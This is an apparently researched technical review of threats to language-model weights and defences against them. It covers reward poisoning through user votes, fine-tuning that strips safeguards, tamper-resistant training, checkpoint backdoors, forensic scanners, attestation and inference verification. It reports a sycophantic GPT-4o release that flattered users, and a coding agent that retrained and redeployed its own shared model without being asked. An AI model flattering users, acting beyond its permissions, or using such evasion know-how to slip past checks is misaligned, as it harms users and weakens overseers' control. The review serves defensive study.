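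Smaller companies can build a similar loop. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, part of the documentation for an open-source training program, explains how to turn accepted and rejected code suggestions directly into rewards. A suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within ten seconds. The system then trains the model and sends the new weights back to the live service.

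OpenAI updates its models less often but has also used votes as a reward. In April 2025 it released a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI had trained this version with an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

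The case shows that a bad update can pass a large company's checks, although nobody attacked the system and OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Most of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. A few expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The release reached all users on 25 April. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

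A provider could also be more selective about which feedback changes the weights. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) argues that some user replies give no reliable basis for a lasting change, and that others should change the model's behavior only on certain tasks. The paper aims to improve learning, and a malicious user could still write feedback that looks reliable.

### Limits that researchers have proved

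Unlike tests of particular attacks, a proof can cover every attack within a threat model. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derives such a guarantee for systems that learn continually. The attacker sees the model's parameters after every update and uses them to choose the next poisoned example. Each example has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker, who must choose from a limited set.

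Let h(θ) be the harm when the parameters are θ, and let z be the attacker's example. For any function λ, the long-run average harm is at most

max over θ and z of { h(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) }

Here E[λ(θ′)] is the expected value of λ after the next update. Increases and decreases in λ cancel in the long run, so adding them doesn't change the average harm. But a well-chosen λ can make the maximum much smaller, which makes the guarantee more useful.

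The bound applies to any learning rule in principle, but it is hard to calculate because it requires a maximum over every possible setting of the parameters. Bose and colleagues calculated it for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. They also applied it to a reward model trained on human ratings of helpfulness, but this model was only a linear function of features from a fixed language model. They leave deep learning to future work. Even a guarantee for a reward model wouldn't limit what a language model learns from the reward model's scores.

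*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), by Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, examines which problems an attacker can poison while changing the rewards very little. A learner repeatedly makes decisions and receives rewards. The attacker sees everything and can alter any reward. The attack succeeds if the learner makes the attacker's chosen decisions almost all the time while the average size of the changes per round shrinks towards zero.

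The paper proves that this is possible exactly when some alternative reward function leaves the rewards for the attacker's chosen decisions unchanged, makes those decisions better than all others by a clear margin, and stays within a size limit. The attacker then has to alter rewards only when the learner chooses something else, which happens less and less often.

A problem can resist attack when its rewards depend on the same unknown number. Suppose each reward equals w times a known feature of the decision. The attacker's preferred decision has a feature of 0.5, the better decision has a feature of 1, and w is 0.6, so the rewards are 0.3 and 0.6. If the attacker keeps the first reward at 0.3, w must stay at 0.6, and so must the second reward. The attack therefore can't succeed with little tampering. If the two rewards depended on separate numbers, the attacker could lower the second without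 changing the first.

The proof assumes that rewards and the effects of decisions are linear in known features, and that the learner's decisions approach the best possible ones over time. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues approximated several more realistic test environments as linear problems, and found that the theory also predicted which of them were easy to poison. They warn that the guarantee may not hold for the original environments. Language models fit the assumptions even less well. The attacker is also different, because a user of a chat service can't alter other people's votes but can do harm without controlling nearly all the answers.

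*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses a setting closer to how companies train language models. It derives limits on how many poisoned comparisons an attacker needs to make a model behave in a chosen way. When the chosen behaviour is far from the original model's, DPO tends to keep the model closer to the original than training with a separate reward model does. The weak DPO results in *LLM Hypnosis* are consistent with this, although KTO doesn't use a separate reward model.

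Nika and colleagues' limits also depend on how much clean data the provider already has, whereas Hillel and colleagues found that clean data made little difference. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Nika and colleagues assume linear rewards and an attacker who knows the whole system and can construct almost any comparison. But a provider can't yet use their theory to calculate how many ordinary votes would protect a real language model from 200 malicious ones.

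## What changes when an attacker can fine-tune or replace the whole model?

The attackers so far could change a model only in a restricted way, for example through one adapter, a few bits or a share of the ratings. An attacker who can fine-tune or replace the whole model can change every weight. Such an attacker is limited by how much control other people keep, which depends on the attacker's position. "Checkpoint" in the last row means a saved file of a model's weights.

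| Attacker | What they can change | What the provider still controls | Whom the change affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | The training examples, and sometimes the settings | Data checks, the training method, tests of the tuned model, filters on its answers, and whether to keep serving it | Users of the tuned copy |
| Holder of an open-weight model | Every weight and all the software around the model | Nothing after release | Users of that copy and its descendants |
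| Someone who can overwrite a checkpoint | Every weight, before others load the file | Nothing in the file, but whoever loads it can still test it and limit what the model may do | Everyone who loads it |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains why the developer of an open-weight model has little control after release. Anyone who runs the model can switch off the filters that came with it, nobody can monitor all the copies, and the developer can't recall them. OpenAI was able to withdraw its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, but it has no way to withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

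### Fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service trains a private copy of a model on examples a customer uploads, then lets the customer query that copy. The customer usually doesn't receive the weights.

A small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and the model then answered other harmful requests. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still cites the result as an example of the threat.

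Providers of closed models now screen the data that customers upload, but *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can write data that passes the screen. An attacker can mix a small share of harmful examples into harmless ones, or train in a backdoor. Testing the tuned model may reveal weakened safeguards, but it won't reveal a backdoor unless the tests happen to include its trigger.

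Screening can also fail because the data contain nothing harmful. Hossain and colleagues score a model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they are. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. Both figures come from the most damaging of 40 training configurations, so an ordinary customer would probably do less harm by accident. To have a chance of noticing this kind of damage, a provider has to test the tuned model rather than only check the data.

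The provider can also add its own safety examples to the customer's data, penalise drift away from safe behaviour during training, or repair the weights afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that these defences require central control over fine-tuning, so they can't protect open-weight models. A service can also give up some of this control, as in Antonelli and colleagues' test-time training experiment, where the service let customers choose the training settings.

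### How tamper-resistant training works

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves. Tamper-resistant training tries to add that protection by simulating fine-tuning attacks before release.

One of the best-known methods is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe how it works. The developer makes a copy of the current weights θ and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples, as an attacker would. The developer then measures how strongly the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals, and adjusts the original weights to reduce that preference. In simplified form, the training minimises

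L(θ) = E[L_safety(attack(θ))] + λ L_useful(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many attacks. L_safety is high when the attacked model is more likely to give harmful answers than safe ones. L_useful is high when the original model gets worse at ordinary tasks, and λ sets how much L_useful counts. If the training works, an attacker who starts from θ makes slow progress.

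A real attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the model for thousands of steps, where a step is one update on a small batch of examples. In Kuo and colleagues' own TAR training, each simulated attack lasted between 4 and 16 steps.

### Independent tests of tamper resistance

Papers on tamper-resistant training often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. Casper and colleagues observe that even the best methods have held for only several hundred steps when other teams tested them. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), independent tests by Che and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues both found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

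In TamperBench, a broader test, Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences. They counted only attacks that left a model with at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge and reasoning test, because an attack can also ruin the model. Without this limit, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on that test, down from 59%, so its compliant answers might have been of little use.

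Every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst-case score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Larger models were no safer. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a harmfulness score of 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples.

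The defences did better against a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data, and tuned two defences against it. One, Booster, cut the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength version, every defended model scored at least 0.82.

The provider of a fine-tuning service can limit attackers to 64 steps, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do. If the provider also screens out most harmful examples, a defence that fails for open weights may still be useful. None of these tests covered that combination on a real service.

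### Simulating longer attacks

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* tries to make the rehearsal more realistic. Its method, PATCHER, simulates an attack of 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. Repeating such a long attack before every defensive update would be too expensive, so PATCHER reuses the same δ for up to 1,000 updates before computing a new one. Each update trains the model to refuse harmful requests both with and without δ:

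α L_refuse(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L_refuse(θ)

The paper also derives a bound on how far the defender's updates can be from the ideal ones. Leaving out smaller terms, the relative error is at most

η [M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train)]

T_train and T_test are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, η is the step size, and the other constants describe the shape of the losses. The second term is zero when the simulated attack is as long as the real one. The first term grows with the length of the real attack, so the bound gives no useful guarantee against an attacker who keeps fine-tuning. The bound also assumes that the defender simulates the attack with the attacker's data.

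The experiments suggest that this last assumption matters a lot. The test attack trained the model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The table gives the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using harmful training examples from each of three sources. PATCHER's simulated attacks used only examples from BeaverTails.

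| Defence | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56% | 70% | 76% |
| TAR | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| PATCHER | 18% | 37% | 71% |

PATCHER gave strong protection against the kind of attack data used in its training, but almost none against Toxic-DPO. Its advantage also shrank as the attacker's dataset grew. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training. The experimenters' setup may partly explain this result, but it is consistent with the other independent tests.

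Kuo and colleagues found that simple changes without fine-tuning also got past two of these safeguards. They argue that such safeguards suppress harmful answers but leave the underlying knowledge in the model, where an attacker can still get at it.

### Filtering hazardous material from pretraining

A developer could instead filter the pretraining data so that the model never learns the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They used a keyword list to flag documents containing at least two suspicious terms. The strong version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data. In a weaker version, a small classifier rechecked some flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless during the final stage of training.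 Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on biology questions that are harmless in themselves but could be relevant to weapons. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a version that scored each answer separately. The strong filter brought the model down to about chance on that version, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

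The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled one of them, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics. The same training had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

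Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps does not cost much. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. If that is the time for one run, it would cost around $170 at the $5 per GPU-hour assumed in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). That study removed viral proteins from the training data of biological models with up to 3 billion parameters, and estimates that a full adversarial fine-tuning run costs about $50. A group with a few thousand dollars could far exceed the attack budgets in both studies. Finding enough specialist text might be harder than paying for the computing.

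Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on the biothreat questions. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied a helpful passage. A person who already has the passage may not gain much from the model, although a model could still help them find, combine or understand several passages.

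Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works best for whole areas of science or engineering, and does much less to prevent toxic language, make a model refuse harmful requests or remove niche scientific topics. They also report that one attempt to filter gpt-oss's data was ineffective, and that developers often publish too little about their filters for anyone to work out why.

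### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add a second layer to filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on some of the removed documents in the opposite direction, which makes the model worse at predicting them. In its simplest form, that step is

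θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text)

where c sets the strength of the suppression. An ordinary training step has a minus sign there.

They measured resistance by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted new ones as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions. The third column is for a model that was pretrained on filtered data and then given unlearning training.

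| Model size | Filtering documents | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering individual tokens | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression became more effective as the models grew, while the benefit of unlearning hardly changed. In the largest model, suppression raised the budget an attacker needed to about 20 times that needed with filtering alone. It had little effect on general text but made the model somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

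Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the largest model's pretraining data, and an attacker with a modern GPU could fine-tune on that many in minutes. Filtering alone withstood 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning here, compared with 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' tests.

That 3,000-fold difference probably comes mostly from how the two papers measure success. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes much less text than learning enough facts to answer difficult questions. O'Brien and colleagues' models were also about seven times as large as Glarou and Jaggi's largest, and saw over 25 times as much text in pretraining. We therefore can't apply a figure such as "2 million tokens" or "10,000 steps" to another model or another test of recovery.

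Steps are an especially poor unit for comparison because each one used four short examples in the PATCHER tests but up to 33,000 tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack.

### Backdoors written into checkpoints

Tamper resistance is meant to stop people from misusing their own copy of a model. An attacker who overwrites a checkpoint wants to affect everyone else who loads it, and may leave the safeguards intact. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* tested this attack on 18 models with 124 million to 31 billion parameters. The attacker needs write access to the file, some ordinary text, and a computer that can run the model. A consumer graphics card was enough for the smaller models.

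The clearest success was with Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Changing about 0.0002% of its weights, or roughly 5,600, made it produce a chosen marker word in response to a trigger. Making the changes took five and a half minutes. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position.

The attack worked much less cleanly on other models. With the initial settings, it produced the complete marker in eight of the 18 models, and different triggers or larger changes raised the total to 11. Some of the other runs were incomplete, so the failures don't show that those models are immune. Of the six altered models the study compared closely with their originals, only Phi-2 stayed within the study's limit for changes in ordinary behaviour. Phi-4-mini's perplexity on the eight prompts rose from 33 to almost 10,900, so the model would be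 obviously broken.

A marker word does no harm by itself. In a few models, the trigger instead produced text formatted as a request to use a software tool. The program around the model may carry out such a request, reject it, or ask the user first. The study didn't carry out any of the requests, so it doesn't show that an attacker could take over an agent this way.

The company in the running example would have had some accidental protection because it rounds weights to 4 bits. In the study's simulated 4-bit tests, the marker never appeared after rounding, though the backdoor had worked before rounding in only three of the six models. The attacker had not planned for rounding, but an attacker can. Li and colleagues built adapters that misbehave only on a rounded base.

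### How well forensics works

A defender with a trusted copy of the original model can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model. In Phi-2, this made the backdoor easy to spot, since the largest change to any row of weights was 226 standard deviations above the average. But the same check flagged a model fine-tuned for a harmless purpose. A company that expects an exact copy can reject any file that differs, but one that deliberately downloaded a fine-tuned version has to work out which differences are malicious.

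The study also built a scanner that needs neither a clean copy nor any knowledge of the trigger. It feeds the model rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual activations, and searches the model's output for signs of an attempted action, such as running a program or downloading a file. In a test on 22 models, it gave these verdicts:

| Actual state | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
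|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner's "backdoored" verdict was always right, and the scanner often recovered the trigger and the action too, which an investigator can check. The "suspicious" verdict was almost useless for deciding which models to accept, because it was given to every model not called "backdoored", including at least one that had a backdoor.

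Four out of five may also be too optimistic, because the study refined the scanner's rules on some of the same models. The scanner gives its strongest verdict only when the output looks like an attempted action. A backdoor that made an assistant misstate a contract, for example, would probably be rated no worse than "suspicious". In a separate test, a small model with a backdoor that produced ordinary text was rated no worse than that.

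### When maintenance permissions amount to weight access

An organisation can grant the ability to replace a checkpoint without thinking of it as access to the weights. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a coding agent that had to fix wrong answers from an application. The agent and the application ran on the same open-weight model, and the agent could access the weights, the training tools and the deployment system. It retrained the shared model and deployed the new version, although nobody had told it to train or replace anything.

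Each of those permissions has an ordinary engineering use, but together they amount to full control over the weights. Anyone who took over such an agent would have that control too. In the running example, the list of people and tools that can replace the model therefore has to include the few engineers with write access to the file store, every maintenance tool that can start a training job and deploy the result, and everyone who can give such a tool instructions.

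## Can a serving system prevent or detect unauthorised weight changes?

A company can check a model's weights at several points between their publication and the model's answer to a customer. Each check can detect only changes made before it runs, so an attacker can evade it by changing the weights later.

| Point | How someone could change the weights | Check | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
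| Download | Replace the published file | Hash and signature | The file is the one the publisher signed |
| Storage | Overwrite the file, or tamper with its conversion to 4 bits | Hash of the converted file | The file hasn't changed since the company recorded the hash |
| Loading | Swap the data on disk after an earlier check | Hash check on every read, backed by attestation | The server loaded the expected data |
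| Update command | Send new weights to the running server | Access control | The sender had permission |
| Memory | Flip stored bits | Error-correcting memory, run-time checksums | The weights in memory still match those the server loaded |
| Computation | Run different weights from the advertised ones | Verification of the computation | The calculations tested match the advertised weights |

### Hashes and signatures

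A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash, often 32 bytes long. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The company can check a download by comparing its hash with the correct one, but this protects the download only if the correct hash comes from somewhere the attacker can't alter. The publisher can also sign the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

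*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing models. The publisher lists the hash of every file in a release, and one signature covers the whole list. The list can include configuration files and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so a company can detect changes to those as well as to the weights. NVIDIA signs every model in its catalogue this way. Its serving software compares checksums automatically, but customers have to verify the signature themselves, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*.

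Like a matching hash, a valid signature shows where a file came from, not that it is harmless. The signature also stops matching when a company converts the file. In the running example, the developer signed the original weights, but the company serves a version rounded to 4 bits. An inspector could repeat the rounding and compare the results, but different software environments can produce slightly different rounded files from the same original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) tested a rule that tolerates such differences and flags a model only if more than 0.19% of its weights differ noticeably from the expected ones. The rule did not flag a published file that wasn't used to set the limit, and it flagged every model in which at least 0.2% of the weights had been altered.

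A rule that tolerates differences in 0.19% of weights would allow about two million changes in a model with 1.1 billion rounded weights. PrisonBreak removed models' safeguards by flipping at most 25 bits, so this rule would miss it. The company can avoid the problem by rounding the weights itself on a machine it trusts, recording the hash of the result, and then accepting only an exact match.

### Attestation

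Someone who controls the server's storage could swap the weights after the company checks the file but before the server loads it. Attestation can help guard against this. Some processors hash the software a machine starts with and sign the hash with a key built into the chip. A customer can then compare the signed hash with the expected one.

Ordinary attestation doesn't cover the weights, because the server reads them from disk after the measurement. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models on secure hardware, solves this by attesting to a hash of the weights and to the code that enforces it. It splits the model into 4-kilobyte blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes groups of hashes until one root hash is left. The processor measures the root hash as part of the start-up settings. Whenever the server reads a block, the operating system recalculates the hashes from that block up to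 the root and refuses to return the data if they don't match. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks, but with 128 hashes in each group, the path from a block to the root has only four steps.

Tinfoil's hashes take up about 0.8% extra storage, and loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the method causes no slowdown but also does no further checking, so it would not detect a later bit flip.

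Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a commercial service that attests to both the CPU and the GPU. On servers with AMD processors, the customer's software sends a random number and checks that the signed reply includes it, so the server can't reuse an old reply. But the measurements date from start-up, and cover the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the inference program and its permitted configuration. Cohere's list doesn't include weights, so a customer would have to find out whether the measured program checks them.

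Cohere also points out that the attested code has to be trustworthy. It publishes the source so that outsiders can rebuild the program and compare the measurements. The weights have to be trustworthy too. If the company in the running example approves a backdoored adapter and adds its hash to the permitted list, attestation will confirm that the server loaded that adapter.

### Confidential inference

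Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for running a model on another company's servers without letting that company read the weights or the users' text. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine whose memory even the operating system can't read. The hardware disables debugging tools and can attest to the code inside this environment.

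The weights reach this environment in five steps:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The protected environment starts and copies in the encrypted file.
3. It creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public one to a key service, as part of a signed attestation.
4. The key service checks the attestation, encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key, and sends it back.
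5. The environment decrypts the weights and loads the model.

Only an environment running approved code should be able to obtain the key. But the design's loading program can run many different models, so attesting to the program does not by itself identify the weights. To prove which weights it loaded, a system also needs something like Tinfoil's root hash.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish flaws in the underlying hardware and software from risks that the system's builders introduce. For example, if the environment can obtain the key while running in debug mode, an attacker can watch what happens inside. The key service's access policy is another risk, because anyone who can edit it can give themselves the key. A thief who takes over an administrator's cloud account might be able to edit the policy.

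Old versions of the environment are also dangerous. If the owner retires one because of a security flaw but forgets to withdraw its access to the key, an attacker can start it, obtain the key as usual, and exploit the flaw.

An attacker could also compromise the computer that builds the program and add malicious code before anyone measures it. Attestation would not reveal the change, because the measured program would already contain the malicious code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest reproducible builds as one remedy, where several parties compile the same source code separately and check that they get identical programs.

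The paper presents a design and reports no experiments. It also doesn't cover training or fine-tuning, so the company in the running example would need a separate way to protect its session updates and weekly feedback training.

### Secrecy and integrity

Keeping weights secret is different from keeping them unchanged. The company in the running example serves a public model, so it gains little from hiding the base weights, but it still needs to know that nobody has altered them. In its list of controls for model weights, RAND recommends encryption and restricted access to prevent theft, and hashes, checksums and signatures to protect against modification.

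Some systems try to keep the weights secret and verify the computation with only a small protected environment. The environment sends most of the arithmetic to an ordinary GPU, which the attacker may control. To keep the weights secret, it disguises them and adds random noise to the activations it sends. To check the GPU's results, it mixes in test inputs with known correct outputs. The attacker shouldn't be able to distinguish these tests from real inputs.

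Making fresh noise or tests for every request is slow, because the protected environment has to work out their effects itself. Many designs therefore prepare a few vectors in advance, m₁ to m_K, and combine them with new random coefficients each time:

m′ = α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + … + α_K m_K

If F is the GPU's calculation, the environment can get the expected result cheaply from stored values, because F is linear:

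F(m′) = α₁F(m₁) + α₂F(m₂) + … + α_K F(m_K)

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that this shortcut breaks both guarantees. With K = 10, every test lies in the same ten-dimensional subspace of a space with thousands of dimensions. An attacker who watches enough requests can identify that subspace and use it to recognise the tests, then answer them correctly and tamper with everything else. The same weakness in the noise lets an attacker recover the secret weights.

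Using fresh noise is safe but very slow. In a version of Llama 3 8B that used noise to protect its weights, the first word of an answer took 187 seconds with fresh noise and 3.6 seconds with the shortcut. The attack on the integrity check was simulated, but it relies on the mathematics, not on a flaw in a particular chip. Saini and colleagues assume that the protected environment is perfectly secure, and their result doesn't apply to systems that keep the whole model and the GPU inside it.

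### Commands that replace weights

Serving programs often include a command for replacing a model's weights while the server is running. Reinforcement learning systems use it to load each new version of the weights into the live model. Anyone who can send this command can change any of the weights without altering the file that the company hashed and signed.

In vLLM, the API key that protects ordinary requests does not protect the weight-update command. vLLM's security page advises operators to put the server behind a proxy that lets through only approved requests. It also warns that vLLM loads files from its cache without checking their integrity, and some of these files can run code. An attacker who can write to the cache could therefore take control of the server even if every weight file matches its hash.

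SGLang had more serious problems. In July 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, described six vulnerabilities in the program. Two, in functions for loading adapters and updating weights, could let an attacker run their own code on the server. Most of the six required no login, and no patch was available when the advisory came out. CERT/CC advised operators to keep the affected interfaces away from untrusted networks and turn off any they don't use.

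Access control shows only that the sender had permission. The coding agent that Irregular described had permission to train and deploy the shared model, although nobody had asked it to do so.

### Verifying the computation

A customer who can't inspect the server can still check its answers. Most research on such checks is about providers that save money by quietly serving a cheaper model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. Rounding or configuration errors could explain some of these mismatches.

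One way to detect changed weights is to rerun the request on a trusted copy of the model and compare the outputs. *DiFR* (2025) uses the same random seed for both runs, so an honest server should choose nearly the same tokens as the copy. With 300 tokens, it could distinguish a model rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. The method requires enough computing power to run the trusted copy.

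Other methods compare activations instead of tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a provider could get around these by writing any text it liked, running the correct model over that text, and reporting the resulting activations. The activations would match whether or not the model had generated the text.

Cryptographic proofs give stronger guarantees. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, proves, layer by layer, that the provider used the weights it had committed to, without revealing them. Such proofs can be very slow to produce. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, according to *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026).

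TensorCommitments is much faster because it checks only a sample of the computation. The server runs the model and records each layer's output activations. It then sends the customer a commitment, a short code that fixes these numbers without revealing them. The customer chooses which layers and entries to check only after receiving the commitment. The server reveals those entries, with proofs that they match the commitment, and the customer recalculates them from their inputs and the published weights.

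The recalculation is essential, because a server could run the wrong model and commit accurately to that model's activations. The threat model covers servers that add noise to the weights or activations, run a cheaper model, or tamper with the text.

On Llama 2, the method detected 96.0% of attacks, compared with 82.6% for TOPLOC, an earlier method that compares activations. The server's extra work took 98.6 milliseconds, or 0.97% of the time needed for the answer. The customer's work took 12 milliseconds and needed no GPU. Detection rates on three newer models were between 94.9% and 96.3%. The method detected a provider rounding weights to 4 bits somewhat less often, 90% of the time.

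The results also depend on whether the attacker knows how the customer chooses which layers to check. If the customer always checks the layers that most affect the output, an attacker who knows this can tamper with other layers and never be caught, though only 4% of such attacks changed the output. When the customer chose layers at random, 20% of attacks escaped detection, but 11% of all attacks both escaped detection and changed the output.

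Baser and colleagues derive a limit on how often tampering can pass. Leaving out a negligible term,

P(pass) ≤ 1 − p[1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

Here p is the probability that the customer checks the altered layer, ρ is the share of that layer's checkable entries that are noticeably wrong, and k is the number of entries sampled. An adapter usually changes nearly all of a layer's outputs, so a few samples should be enough to detect it if the changes are large. A flipped bit may change only one output in 4,096. In that case, the formula guarantees only a 2.4% chance of detection, even if the customer checks the altered layer and samples 100 entries. The experiments added noise to whole layers and did not test flips of a few bits.

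The guarantee also doesn't cover errors within the method's tolerance, and it depends on an honest initial set-up. In the running example, the customer would need to know both the published weights and the effective weights, which include the session update the company had just made.

### Models that update themselves

All of these checks compare the model with a known reference. A system that updates its own weights by design has no fixed reference, so a changed hash may only reflect a normal update. The company needs to check how the weights changed, limit how much they can change, and be able to undo the change.

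For the first task, the company could keep a signed log. Each entry would contain hashes of the old weights, the training data, the update settings, the new weights and the previous entry. Altering an old entry would then break the links to all the later ones. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a similar chain of signed records from training data to individual answers. Sharif states that no production system yet signs its answers in a way that ties them to a model version and its training data. Cohere attaches an attestation certificate to every response, but the certificate covers the hardware, software and policy.

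Some parts of such a log already exist for models that don't change. Tinfoil, for example, publishes the hashes of its model releases in a public repository and records the resulting measurements in an append-only log. The company in the running example could do the same for its weekly feedback adapter. But a log would record 200 malicious votes in the same way as 200 honest ones, so it would help the company find the responsible update later but wouldn't help it recognise the update as harmful beforehand.

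Logs also help establish which version someone tested. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits, argues that audit evidence expires whenever a provider changes the model. It advises companies to record which version answered each request and to treat every change as a reason for a new audit. Repeating the audit after each change is feasible for a weekly adapter, but not for thousands of session updates a day.

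A limit on each update might reduce the need for new audits. The in-cell method of Liu and colleagues keeps every weight within the interval that rounds to its released 4-bit code. In simplified form, the new weight is

w′ = w + M tanh(u)

where u is the number that training adjusts and M is the furthest the weight may move. Since tanh is always between −1 and 1, no amount of training should push the weight past its limit. Subtracting the update restores the released model exactly.

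Liu and colleagues built this and tested it on models with up to 27 billion parameters. In an 8-billion-parameter model, all 6.9 billion constrained weights still rounded to their released codes after each of six updates. The limit failed only in two long runs on a smaller model, where one weight out of 1.4 billion left its interval. Each update uses up some of the available room, so the owner has to round the model again periodically, which creates a new file with a new hash.

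Keeping the weights within set intervals does not ensure that the model behaves acceptably. In one test, a badly failed update stayed within every interval but left the model producing nonsense. Most of a set of new facts could also be added without leaving the intervals, so false facts presumably could be too. Liu and colleagues don't claim that tests of the released model remain valid after an update, and they didn't test malicious updates.

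A company could also compare the new weights with the old ones. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) found that training a model to comply with harmful requests leaves a measurable pattern in the difference. An auditor can look for this pattern without seeing the training data or querying the model. The paper covers only training on example answers, so the method may not work on updates trained on ratings.

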